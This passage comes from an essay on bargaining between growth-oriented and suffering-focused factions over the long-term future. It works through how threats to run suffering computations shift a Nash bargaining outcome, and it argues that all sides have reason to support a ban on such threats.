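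Suffering computations could serve the same purpose. With Tomasik's original numbers, the growth-oriented side could threaten that, if it wins without a deal, it will run enough of them to give the other side a score of −50. If the threat is credible and carrying it out would not lower the growth-oriented side's own score, the suffering-focused side's fallback drops from 20 to 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. The Nash solution then moves from (33.3, 88.9) to (20, 96), so the growth-oriented side gains about 7 points without running any suffering computations.

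Growth-oriented people who hate suffering would find this threat hard to make, because carrying it out would be bad by their own values and so their rivals might not believe them. They would therefore lose little by promising never to make it. A faction indifferent to suffering would lose those 7 points by making the same promise. But compensating that faction for its promise would reward the threat and could encourage others to make threats of their own.

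People who share the aversion to suffering could also be victims of threats. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that those with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. On views that weigh bad things heavily, the suffering from even a few executed threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. Forethought's essay on moral public goods adds that cooperation around shared values might make a group easier to threaten. It says the members would probably still come out ahead by their own values, but people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes might not.

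Both sides therefore have a reason to want a ban that covers threats by anyone, including third parties. *Convergence and Compromise* leaves open whether every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and whether such a system would be stable. A group would have a reason to oppose the system if it expected to gain more from making threats than it would lose from receiving them.
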